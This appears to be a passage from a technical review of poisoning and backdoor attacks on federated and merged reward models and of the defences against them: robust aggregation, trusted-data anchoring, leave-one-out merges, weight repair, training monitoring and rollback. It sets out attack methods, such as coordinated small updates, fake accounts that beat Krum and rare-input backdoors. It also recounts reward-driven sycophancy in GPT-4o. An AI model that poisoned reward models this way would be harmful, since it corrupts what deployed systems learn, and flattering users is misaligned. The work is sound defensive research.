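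Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, showed that small, coordinated changes like these defeat the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan. Bulyan applies Krum repeatedly, then takes a trimmed mean of the updates it selected. They tested image classifiers that many machines trained together. When a fifth of the machines were malicious, accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, fell by 50%. The same approach planted backdoors without reducing accuracy. The attackers didn't need to see anyone else's data, because they could estimate how much honest updates vary from the machines they controlled.

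Robust aggregation rules can also fail for language models, even when the attackers make no effort to hide. In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama2-7B with ten participants, three of whom trained on harmful answers. Without an attack, a classifier judged 66.2% of the model's replies to harmful requests safe. Under attack, this share fell to 26.0% with a plain average, 23.9% with the median, 26.4% with the trimmed mean and 27.9% with Krum. Fine-tuning the finished model on 1,000 examples of safe and helpful answers raised this share to 84.2%.

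Ye and colleagues explain that honest and malicious participants were teaching the model nearly the same thing, to answer directly and in detail, so their updates looked alike. In one test, Krum gave two honest participants no weight. The experiment is somewhat unfair to the aggregation rules, though, because only three participants took part in each round. Attackers were therefore in the majority about 18% of the time, and Krum needs at least five contributions to tolerate one attacker.

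### A bounded error can still reverse a ranking

The median stays within the range of the honest values, but that range often includes zero, so the median can have the wrong sign. *Fall of Empires* gives an example with three honest values of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two malicious values of −2 and −4. The median of all five is −0.1. The values in that paper are gradients, so the wrong sign moves a training step in the wrong direction. If they were reward margins between two answers, the merged model would prefer the wrong answer.

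This matters more often when the answers are close. Two attackers among five can always pull the median down to the smallest honest margin. If honest margins follow a normal distribution, the smallest of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations below their mean. The attackers can therefore reverse most pairs whose typical honest margin is well below 0.85 standard deviations, but few pairs whose margin is large. They have more influence over which of several good answers wins than over whether a terrible answer beats a good one. They can still plant a biased preference this way, because best-of-N often chooses between nearly tied answers.

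### Backdoors on rare inputs

In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) introduced backdoors that act on inputs that look easy but almost never appear in training or test data. They planted these backdoors in federated models for image classification, character recognition, text prediction and sentiment analysis. They also proved that a model robust to backdoors would in general be robust to adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that fool a model. Because nobody had achieved adversarial robustness, they did not expect a general defence against backdoors soon.

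Backdoors that target rare inputs are hard to outvote because honest contributors have little or no data on those inputs. Their weights don't push the merged model towards the right behaviour, so a small change from one contributor can determine how it responds. In reward models, the equivalent would be a planted preference about an obscure medicine or a small country's election.

Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2025) argue in *SpectralKrum* that no defence based only on aggregating updates can fully remove a well-made backdoor, because the backdoor's updates are geometrically indistinguishable from honest ones. Their argument is about rules applied to weights.

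A median of scores is safer against backdoors, but it is also weaker on rare inputs. Its error grows with the spread of the honest models' scores, which tends to be wider on subjects that were rare in their training data. Suppose the honest scores for an obscure product have three times the standard deviation of those for ordinary answers. Two attackers among seven models can then raise the product's score by about 1.5 times the ordinary standard deviation, compared with about 0.5 times for an ordinary answer.

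### When honest contributors disagree

Robust rules can also fail when nobody is malicious. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) proves that a plain average finds the best solution to some simple training problems where the median and Krum never do, however many honest participants take part.

In their simplest example, an odd number of participants each submit +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true mean is 0, but the median and Krum can only return +1 or −1, however many participants there are. Skewed distributions cause the same problem. In another example, the mean is 1.5 and the median is about 1.26, and even unlimited data would not close the gap.

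The theorem covers participants who draw from the same data, so it applies even when contributors have the same aims. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) studied participants with different data in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*. They trained a classifier of handwritten digits with 20 honest participants and made some digits much rarer than others. All the rules in the table did well when every participant had a similar mix of digits.

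| Rule | Accuracy, similar data | Accuracy, different data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% |
| Median | 97.7% | 80.4% |

When contributors' data differed, models trained with the median or Krum learned to recognize only the two or three most common digits. Test accuracy remained fairly high only because those digits made up most of the test set.

The loss can be much larger on harder tasks. Tripathi and colleagues trained a small classifier on CIFAR-10 with 100 participants, many of whom had only a few of the ten categories. Krum's accuracy, averaged over the training rounds, was 26.8% without an attack and between 26% and 28% under each of six attacks. The attacks made almost no difference because disagreement among honest participants had already made Krum inaccurate. Without an attack, the median averaged 48.0%, multi-Krum 51.7% and the trimmed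 mean 55.2%. The comparison left out the plain average, so it doesn't show how much accuracy those three rules lost.

Reward models could differ at least as much as these classifiers. One contributor may train on medical questions and another on fiction, and labellers in different countries may disagree about what counts as rude. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) similarly points out that when language-model agents pass their internal states to each other, an honest specialist can look like an outlier because it saw information the others did not.

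Suppose seven honest reward models compare two answers to a medical question. Answer B is confident, and answer A adds a necessary warning. Five general models prefer B by 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 points, and two models from medical contributors prefer A by 3 and 4. The mean favours A by 0.76. The median favours B by 0.3, and Krum also favours B because it picks one of the general models. Neither rule can distinguish the two specialists from the two attackers who reported 5.

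Disagreement among labellers also weakens Kleine Buening and colleagues' theorem on strategyproof training. Their limit on how far the policy falls short of the optimum includes a term for using a median instead of a mean, which they show disappears if all labellers want the same thing. When labellers differ, the proof relies on the median getting close to the mean as more of them join, but it may not. If 60% of labellers give a feature no weight and 40% give it a weight of 1, the mean is 0.4, but the median in a large group is 0.

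### Whether to give up a minority view

A developer can reasonably accept this loss. A rule that uses only the seven margins cannot follow the two specialists and also block two attackers who report the same numbers. The loss is also limited, because the merged reward model falls back on what most contributors believe. A developer who has verified the specialists' identity can use their models separately on medical prompts, without giving unverified contributors the same influence.

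The objections are also strong. The loss occurs in every merge, including the many that may have no attacker, and always affects the same people. Specialists' judgement may be the main reason for inviting outsiders, and the majority can be wrong. The eight open reward models in RewardHackBench chose the properly cautious answer over one without its caveats only 60% of the time on average, so a panel of similar models could easily outvote a specialist who correctly preferred the cautious answer.

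Attackers can also exploit the disagreement. In the digit experiments, Karimireddy and colleagues had five of 25 participants copy one honest participant. Nobody can filter out such copies because they are identical to an honest contribution. When participants had different data, accuracy fell to 64.3% with the median and 37.3% with Krum, but was 92.7% with the plain average. Several contributors submitting lightly modified versions of the same popular reward model could unintentionally have this effect on a merge.

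The better choice depends on what the contributors are judging. If they all judge general helpfulness, a contributor whose judgments are far from the rest is more likely to be careless or hostile than to be the only one who is right, and the loss from using the median seems acceptable. If they bring different expertise, it makes more sense to combine specialists only with others in the same field. But the groups are then smaller, and a field with two contributors has no honest majority if one of them is malicious.

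Clipping, which limits the size of every margin, is a compromise. In the medical example, a limit of 1.5 points gives an average of 0.19 in favour of A, so the specialists still win, but a limit of 0.5 gives an average of 0.1 in favour of B. The limit caps the influence of any two contributors, whether they are doctors or attackers, and the developer can set a different limit for each subject.

Karimireddy and colleagues tested a version for weights called centred clipping, which limits how far each contribution can pull away from a reference point and then averages the results. Accuracy was 98.8% with honest participants who had different data, and 91.5% when five participants copied another. If the reference point is the shared base model, centred clipping is the same as shortening long task vectors and taking a plain average. That defence stopped RogueMerge's backdoor only at its tightest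 setting.

Another proposed defense, bucketing, randomly sorts the contributions into groups, averages each group and applies the robust rule to the averages. The averages of honest groups differ less than the original contributions, but one bad contribution spoils its group's average. With 20 contributors, one attacker and groups of four, at most one of the five averages is bad. With seven contributors, two of them attackers, sorting everyone into pairs with one left over can spoil two of the four averages, and the median then fails. Bucketing is therefore of little use when there are few contributors, as is likely when reward models are merged.

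### How many attackers, and how many people

Chen and colleagues' work on estimating f, the number of attackers, showed that guessing too low is far more dangerous than guessing too high. With seven contributors, a developer can use the median to allow for three attackers, the most possible. If there are only two, this raises the best possible κ from 0.67 to 1.5, a modest tradeoff for not having to know f.

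A developer might estimate f from the chance that any one contributor is malicious. If that chance is 5% for each of seven independent contributors, the probability of two or more attackers is 4.4%, and the probability of the four needed to defeat the median is about 0.02%. The second figure holds only if the contributors are independent. If one person can open four accounts, that person can defeat the median alone, so the relevant probability is the chance that a single determined attacker turns up.

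*Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) describes two kinds of attacker in research on federated learning. One takes over real participants, which is expensive, and usually controls less than 1% of them. The other creates fake participants, for example by running many simulated phones on one computer, and may control more than 10%. The paper describes fake participants as unrealistic for well-protected services such as Google's keyboard, but plausible for less secure platforms.

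Those percentages don't carry over to reward models because the groups of contributors are much smaller. One malicious contributor among seven is already 14% of the group. Fake contributors could also be easy to create, since someone can fine-tune one poisoned reward model in slightly different ways and upload the results from several accounts.

In the example with 1.3, the attacker needs the second account to win. If only one attacking account reports 1.3 alongside the five honest models, Krum's sum for 1.3 is 0.14, and an honest 0.9 or 1.1 wins with a lower sum of 0.09. When the second account also reports 1.3, each copy has a neighbour at distance zero, which lowers its sum enough to win.

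Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance, perhaps with some form of identification. This is a burden for a service with millions of phones but easy with seven contributors, whom the developer can interview or ask to sign a contract. Registration stops one person from posing as four, but four people could still work together, or four honest contributors could use the same poisoned dataset.

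Krum's original guarantee requires at least 2f + 3 contributors to tolerate f attackers, so it covers one attacker among five contributors but none among four. With four contributors and an allowance for one attacker, Krum scores each model by its distance to its nearest neighbour alone. An attacker can therefore copy an honest model and change it slightly, so that the two models tie for the lowest score and Krum has to choose between them. With five contributors, Krum uses the two nearest neighbours, so resembling one honest model is no longer enough to secure the lowest score.

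### One merge instead of many rounds

Researchers designed most of these rules for training in which participants send new updates every round. An attacker who stays within the honest spread can add a small bias each time, and the biases accumulate. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that every rule that ignores history is vulnerable to this. In the worst case, the error after any number of rounds is at least a constant times

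$$\frac{\delta\,\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

where δ is the share of malicious participants, σ² is the variance of the honest updates, and μ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all ignore history.

An aggregation rule that keeps a record of past updates can catch such an attacker. Suppose a participant's update is off by z standard deviations in the same direction each round, and the random variation is independent between rounds. Averaging over T rounds leaves the bias unchanged but shrinks the random error by a factor of √T, so the bias is z√T standard errors from zero. With z at 0.5, the bias is too small to detect after one round but is three standard errors from zero after 36. In tests on CIFAR-10, *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) found that attackers of this kind drifted steadily away from the honest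 median until they crossed a threshold and the algorithm labelled them malicious.

When reward models are merged only once, an attacker can't build up a bias over hundreds of rounds, so the technique in *A Little Is Enough* would probably do less damage than the heavy loss of accuracy the paper reports. But the developer also has no history to examine, and there are no later rounds of honest training to reduce the effect of a mistake. A contributor can also finish building a backdoor before submitting the model, so it doesn't need to accumulate over several rounds.

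The developer can recover some of the benefit of memory by looking across prompts instead of rounds. If one contributor's margin deviates by half a standard deviation in the same direction on 36 unrelated prompts that mention a company, the average deviation is again three standard errors from zero. This method can detect a biased preference only if the developer thinks to test that subject and keeps each contributor's scores separate. A developer who updates the merged model every few months can also keep a record of each contributor, if contributors keep the same identities.

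### Rules anchored on trusted data

Another approach is to compare contributions with something the developer trusts instead of with each other. FLTrust, a rule for federated learning, has the server train its own small update on clean data. It shortens or lengthens every contribution to match that update, then weights each one by how similar its direction is. If τ₀ is the developer's own task vector and τᵢ is a contributor's, a single merge on this principle would be

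$$\phi_{\text{merged}} = \phi_0 + \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\dfrac{\lVert\tau_0\rVert}{\lVert\tau_i\rVert}\,\tau_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \max\big(0,\,\cos(\tau_i,\tau_0)\big)$$

The rule gives no weight to a contribution that points away from the developer's own, however many other contributions agree with it. The rule therefore doesn't need an honest majority or an estimate of f.

*FedReason* (Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour, 2026) compared FLTrust with the usual aggregation rules. Ten participants trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 60 rounds, with moderately uneven data. In the attacks, three participants either sent enlarged updates in the wrong direction or trained on wrong labels. The server had 500 trusted images. The table shows final accuracy.

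| Rule | No attack | Reversed updates | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 87.3% | 10.0% | 78.9% |
| Median | 84.9% | 57.2% | 71.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 86.1% | 51.4% | 71.9% |
| Krum | 53.0% | 51.8% | 52.7% |
| FLTrust | 87.8% | 86.0% | 86.2% |

The figures for the robust rules come from only two runs each, but the gaps are large. Wrong estimates of f can't explain the gaps, because Krum and the trimmed mean were given the true number of attackers.

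The last column matters most for reward models, because wrong labels are the closest match to flipped preferences. In that column, the median and the trimmed mean did worse than a plain average. They still gave malicious participants about 27% of the influence, close to the 29% under the plain average, and they discarded useful differences between honest participants. A developer who replaces averaging with a median of weights could therefore lose accuracy and gain almost no protection.

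Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues also had a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, inspect the updates and write its own aggregation program, which it could test on the trusted images. This approach reached 85.2% and 84.9% under the two attacks. From the first round, it excluded every participant who reversed their updates, but it did not exclude all of those with wrong labels until the eleventh, and in one run it later readmitted them. A developer who merges reward models only once would have to rely on the exclusions made in the first round.

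Trusted data is limited as a defence against poisoned reward models because it can miss backdoors. Clean data can expose both attacks in the study because they damage performance on ordinary images, whereas a backdoor leaves ordinary behaviour unchanged. Suppose that three contributors' task vectors have cosines of 0.6, 0.5 and −0.4 with the developer's own. FLTrust gives them 55%, 45% and 0% of the weight. If a backdoored model with a cosine of 0.55 joins them, it gets a third of the weight.

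The cosines may also carry little information. RogueMerge reports similarities of only 0.02 to 0.04 for honest task vectors from specialised language models, and differences that small could be mostly noise. In a score ensemble, the developer could instead weight each reward model by its accuracy on trusted preference pairs. Either method favours contributors who agree with the developer's data, so it can suppress a minority's preferences as effectively as the median does. The advantage is that the developer chooses that data, and can add trusted medical comparisons if it wants medical specialists to have influence.

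### When contributors exchange text

In some decentralised projects, participants share text instead of weights or scores. Each participant's model answers prompts, an automatic check assigns rewards to the answers, and the text is sent to the other participants, who train on it. Aggregation rules that average, trim or compare vectors cannot be applied because no vectors are shared.

*Hail to the Thief* (2025) studied attacks on this kind of training in mathematics and programming tasks. The check gives one reward to a whole answer, so an answer that ends correctly can earn full reward even if the middle contains unrelated or wrong text. Gensyn, the company behind the research, reports that when a quarter of the participants were malicious, a planted phrase spread almost completely to the honest models within 20 rounds.

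Having several contributors answer each prompt restores some of the protection that an honest majority gives. Under this arrangement, attacks failed when very few contributors were malicious. When a single contributor wrote every answer to a prompt, the attack worked almost as well with few malicious contributors as with many.

The remaining defences examine the text itself. If all participants use the same model, each can check whether its own copy would plausibly have written an answer. This check caught every irrelevant phrase, but only about 20% of subtly wrong equations. A separate language model acting as a judge blocked over 90% of the irrelevant phrases and 95% of the wrong equations, though Gensyn could not make it work for code. The developer also has to trust the judge, which has the same weaknesses as any other scorer.

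These experiments used automatic checks instead of learned reward models, but a developer who collects preference data has a similar problem, since texts and labels are not vectors either. To get numbers it can aggregate, the developer can train a separate reward model on each contributor's data and take the median of the models' scores. This requires one training run per contributor and enough comparisons from each to train a useful model.

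## Testing and repairing the merged reward model

Even if a developer has checked every contribution, the merged model is new and untested. Its weights differ from every contributor's, and a backdoor can stay inactive in one contribution until the merge activates it. Chen and colleagues, who built such backdoors in language models, ran the same detector before and after merging. The detector combines each incoming request with a fixed probe and measures how much the model's output changes. At telling requests with the trigger from requests without it, the detector scored 50% to 57% on the contributed models, where 50% is guessing, and 94% to 100% on the merged ones. It failed before the merge because the contributed models didn't respond to the trigger.

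### Probes and a trusted comparison

The cheapest test is to run the paired probes again, now with a prediction to compare them against. If the merging coefficients add up to one and the task vectors are short, the merged model's response to a feature should be close to the weighted average of the contributors' responses:

$$\delta_{\text{merged}} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i\,\delta_i$$

Here δᵢ is how many points adding the feature contributes to the score from contributor i's model. Suppose that praising a company shifts the scores of five equally weighted models by 0.1, 0, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 points. The merged model's score should then shift by about 0.2. A shift of 0.7 would mean that merging had an effect that averaging the scores would not. The cause could be a dormant preference, or just long task vectors that make the approximation poor. The developer can learn how large the error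 usually is by running the same comparison on harmless features.

The developer can also compare the merged model with a small reward model trained on data it controls. The small model will be less accurate, so the total number of disagreements is weak evidence of poisoning, but a concentration of them in one topic can be informative. If the two models disagree on 20% of ordinary pairs, a topic with 100 pairs should produce about 20 disagreements, with a standard deviation of four. Forty disagreements would be a good reason to read that topic's answers.

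The trusted model is useful only if it doesn't share the flaw. In Hahm and colleagues' experiment, comparison with four outside reward models exposed the preference for the word "AI", but another model trained on the same preference data would probably have agreed with the merged model. Like the earlier checks, both tests miss a backdoor unless some of the pairs contain the trigger.

### Leave-one-out merges

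A leave-one-out test measures what each contributor adds to the merged model:

1. Merge all n contributions and score a fixed set of answer pairs.
2. Make n more merges, each omitting a different contributor, and scale up the remaining coefficients so that their total stays the same.
3. Score the same pairs with each of these merges.
4. For each pair, subtract the margin without contributor i from the margin with everyone included.

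With equal coefficients and short task vectors, the result is approximately

$$m - m_{-i} \approx \frac{m_i - m}{n-1}$$

where m is the full merge's margin between the two answers, m₋ᵢ is the margin without contributor i, and mᵢ is the margin that contributor i's own model gives. If the approximation were exact, the developer could calculate every leave-one-out result from the contributors' own scores, without any extra merges. The extra merges are worth making because they also catch effects that the approximation misses, such as dormant poison or a TIES merge that keeps one contributor's changes at full strength.

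The test needs no training. With ten contributors and 5,000 pairs, it takes 110,000 forward passes, and the developer can delete each reduced merge after scoring the pairs.

The table shows the planted bonus that remains when five contributors have equal coefficients and each attacker's own model adds five points to a harmful answer.

| Merge | One attacker | Two attackers |
|---|---|---|
| All five contributors | 1.0 | 2.0 |
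| Without one attacker | 0 | 1.25 |
| Without one honest contributor | 1.25 | 2.5 |

A single attacker is easy to identify, because the bonus disappears only when that contributor is left out. With two attackers, some of the bonus remains when either one is left out. If the honest models prefer the harmless answer by one point, the harmful answer wins in the full merge and in all five reduced merges, so a developer who records only which answer wins will see no change. The bonus does shrink when an attacker is missing, but leaving out an honest specialist can cause a similar drop on that specialist's subject.

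Omitting two contributors at a time exposes the pair, but the number of merges grows quickly. With ten contributors, testing every pair takes 45 merges and testing every group of three takes 120. It makes sense to start with contributors who share an owner or a dataset.

If an effect disappears when either of two contributors' models is left out of the merge, the two models may be harmful only in combination, like the pairs of language models that Li and colleagues altered. If the effect remains no matter which model is left out, it probably comes from something all the contributors share.

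*Backdoor Vectors* (Pawlak, Dubiński et al., 2025) shows that some triggers for image classifiers exploit a weakness already in the base model, so they work even on a merge of entirely clean models. Excluding a contributor cannot fix this. The weakness also makes dilution less reliable. In a merge of one backdoored model with nine clean ones, a simple trigger worked 0.26% of the time on one dataset, but a trigger designed around the base model's weaknesses worked 84% of the time.

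### How much one bad member harms a system

In *Among Us*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured the damage that one malicious language model does to a group. They started with five specialised versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and added a sixth model. To make it malicious, they gave it harmful instructions in its prompt, pushed its internal activity in a harmful direction, fine-tuned it on wrong or unsafe answers, or trained it by reinforcement learning with the reward model's scores reversed. Only the last two methods change the model's weights, so they tested only those in merges.

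The harm depended on how the system combined its models. In systems that route each question to a single model, average performance over ten benchmarks fell by up to 35%. It fell by up to about 7% when models exchanged text and by up to 8.1% with a merging method called DARE-TIES. Another merging method, greedy soup, showed no average loss. It ranks the models by performance and adds each one only if doing so improves the merged model, so it tends to leave out a model that gives bad answers.

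Those averages can hide a serious failure. When the DARE-TIES merge included the model trained on reversed rewards, the merged model's score on a graph-reasoning benchmark fell from 0.518 to 0.145, while its scores on seven of the other nine benchmarks rose slightly. A developer should set a minimum score for each category of test instead of relying on the overall average.

Yang and colleagues also tried two ways to limit the damage. In the first, the models examined each other's answers or the system fell back on another model. In the second, an outside supervisor scored each model's first answers and disabled the lowest-scoring models. These measures recovered 95.31% of the original performance on average. On a benchmark of requests that a model should decline, they recovered about 89%, and about 75% in the worst case.

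The measures were tested only on routing and text exchange, not on merges. A merged model has no separate members to disable, so a developer would have to score the contributions before merging. The malicious models were also fairly easy to catch because they were meant to give bad answers to ordinary questions. A supervisor or a greedy soup that tested only ordinary answers would probably keep a reward model with a backdoor.

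### Repairing the weights

If the developer knows which contribution is bad, the simplest repair is to merge again without it. Repairing the merged weights makes more sense when the developer suspects poison but can't trace it to a contributor. Researchers have proposed at least three such repair methods but have tested them only on image classifiers built from CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

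*Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for finding weights that can safely be reset to the base model's values. For each task, the method finds a small change to the input that disrupts the merged model, and uses it as a substitute for the unknown trigger. It then learns two masks over the task vectors, one for weights where the tasks interfere with each other and one for weights sensitive to the substitute trigger. It resets the weights under both masks.

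When two of the six merged models were backdoored, attacks on those two models' tasks succeeded 93.1% of the time with a plain average, 70.8% with the most accurate merging method tested, and 64.5% with the paper's own method. Most of the reduction therefore came from the choice of merging method. The paper's safety mask contributed little and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Pawlak and colleagues subtract a backdoor vector from the merged model. This vector is the weights of a backdoored model minus those of a clean model fine-tuned for the same task. Defenders don't have the attacker's vector, so they plant a harmless backdoor of their own, such as one triggered by a white square, and subtract its vector instead. This can work if different backdoors change the weights in similar ways.

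Subtracting the white-square vector modestly reduced attack success in the merge with nine clean models, from 84.0% to 66.8%. Against a stronger attack that combined several backdoors, success barely fell, from 99.99% to 99.83%. According to the paper, the approach remains to be explored in language models.

Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, argue that subtraction also removes useful skills, because the same weights can serve both the backdoor and the honest task. Their method works on features, the numbers that a network calculates from an input before its last layer. It separates features that support the correct label from those that don't, then learns an addition to the input that disturbs the second group and mostly preserves the first. This addition stands in for the trigger. They train a new model to classify images correctly despite it, and merge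 that model's task vector into the suspect merge:

$$\phi_{\text{repaired}} = \phi_0 + (1-\alpha)\,\tau_{\text{merged}} + \alpha\,\tau_{\text{repair}}$$

In a six-task test with two compromised models, they compared their method with backdoor-vector subtraction.

| | Attack success on the two target tasks | Predictions that the trigger changed on the other four tasks | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
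| No repair | 91.90% | 79.95% | 68.99% |
| Backdoor-vector subtraction | 42.94% | 47.97% | 50.11% |
| Feature-space repair | 5.26% | 7.14% | 67.70% |

The repair also held up against an attacker who knew how it worked. In a test with one compromised model, the attack's success rate on the target task fell from 99.96% to 2.38%, though accuracy dropped by 5.6 points. The repair worked less well against an attack that changes fewer weights. The trigger still altered 26.7% of predictions on other tasks, slightly more than with two simpler defences.

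### What a repair for reward models would need

Feature-space repair assumes that blending two models' weights also blends their features. Zhu and colleagues prove that the error in this assumption is at most

$$\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{2}\,\lambda_{\max}\,\lVert\delta\rVert^2$$

where δ is the difference between the two models' weights and λ_max measures how sharply the features curve between them. Doubling the distance between the models quadruples the limit. In their own measurements, the assumption held after training only when α was between about 0.6 and 1, but they used 0.5 for the results in the table. The repair can evidently tolerate some error. Someone would have to measure how much error arises in reward models, which are larger and may curve differently.

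A reward model also makes it harder to separate bad features from good ones. Its last layer multiplies the features z by a single list of weights w, so any change in the features alters the score by

$$\Delta r = w \cdot \Delta z$$

A planted bonus and a real improvement in quality can therefore look identical at the last layer. A classifier has a separate list of weights for each category, so the method has more information to use. For a reward model, the repair would have to rely on differences in earlier layers, or in features that accompany the bonus without affecting the score.

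The repair also needs trustworthy labels. Zhu and colleagues used 10,000 labelled photographs, but people disagree far more often about which of two answers is better than about whether a photograph shows a dog. All three methods are also designed to preserve behaviour on ordinary inputs, so they might preserve a biased preference, which affects those same inputs. A developer that still has the original contributions should therefore prefer a new merge, or a score ensemble of the models it still trusts, to an untested repair.

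### What to watch while the policy trains

Some poison becomes visible only when the policy starts to exploit it. The developer can look for this by saving a sample of the policy's answers every few hundred steps and scoring them with the merged reward model, the trusted model and each contributor's model. With five contributors, scoring 200 answers takes 1,400 forward passes.

A widening gap between the merged and trusted rewards is one warning sign. The two models use different scales, so the developer should measure each reward in standard deviations of that model's scores for the starting policy's answers. If the merged reward has risen by two standard deviations and the trusted reward has fallen, the policy may have found a planted preference or an accidental loophole, or it may have learned to write answers that the small trusted model can't judge properly.

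Rising disagreement among the contributors' models is another sign, but a weak one, because honest models also disagree more as the policy's answers move away from their training data. The developer can learn more by checking which models' scores account for the increase in reward. Suppose five equally weighted models' scores have risen by 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 4.2 points. Their average has risen by one point, and the fifth model accounts for 84% of that. An honest model could also produce this pattern if its scores have an unusually large scale, or if the recent prompts fall within its speciality.

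The developer should also look for words, formats or opinions that suddenly become common in high-scoring answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the goblin episode mentioned earlier, which involved no attacker. After the release of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. Answers in an optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions, so the word was about 78 times as frequent there as in other answers.

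OpenAI found the cause by comparing answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward for the Nerdy personality favoured answers with these words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. A developer can run the same comparison on each contributor's model separately. The use of these words also spread to answers outside the Nerdy personality, even though the reward applied only within it. Monitoring only the prompts where a feature first appeared would therefore miss some of its effects.

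Changing how rewards are combined can cause similar problems even when no component is poisoned. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it too eager to please users. According to Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the changes weakened the main reward that had been restraining this behaviour. Adding an honest contributor's model to a merge could have the same effect, because it reduces the other models' coefficients.

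These signs are reasons to pause training and investigate, but they are not evidence of an attack. The next step is to write probes for the suspected feature and repeat the leave-one-out test with them, which can identify the contribution responsible. The developer should remove a harmful preference whether or not anyone planted it.

### Responding to a bad contribution

Once the developer confirms that a contribution is harmful, it should stop every training run that uses the merged reward model and work out what the model has affected. It can do this only if it has kept the right records from the start.

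| Record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Every contribution as received, with a digital fingerprint of the file, and the shared base model | Merging again without the bad contribution, and finding other places where the same file was used |
| The method and coefficients for every version of the merge | Working out how much influence the contribution had |
| Which version of the reward model scored each stage of each training run | Finding every affected policy |
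| The training prompts and a sample of scored answers | Checking whether the policy encountered the trigger or the favoured feature |
| Policy checkpoints, including one from before each change of reward model | Restarting from a policy that the bad contribution never influenced |
| Where the policy's answers went afterwards | Finding datasets and later models that may have inherited the behaviour |

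Removing the contributor's model and merging again fixes only future scores. A policy already trained on the old scores with reinforcement learning keeps its changed weights when the developer replaces the reward model. With best-of-N, replacing the reward model corrects new selections immediately, although answers selected earlier may still be in a dataset.

Further training with a clean reward model won't necessarily remove the behaviour either. Suppose the poisoned reward raised the share of answers praising a product from 10% to 70%, and the clean reward model scores answers the same with or without the praise. If the developer continues from the affected policy and penalises movement away from it, the optimal policy still praises the product 70% of the time, because praising it less wouldn't raise the reward. A backdoor can also persist if the new training prompts don't contain the trigger,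 because the policy then never produces the bad behaviour during training and the reward model can't penalise it.

The safer response is to return to a checkpoint from before the developer first used the bad contribution and train again. If the developer has kept an older version, users can have it back long before retraining finishes. For example, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update on 25 April 2025 and began rolling it back on 28 April (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025).

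Later models may need repair too. OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained many examples with the creature words, and the habit reappeared even though the model never launched with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool to suppress the habit.

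The developer should choose the checkpoint based on its records of when the policy was first exposed, not on when the behaviour first appeared in tests. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* showed that further training can strengthen a behaviour that hardly ever appears beforehand, so a checkpoint that looks clean could develop the same problem again.
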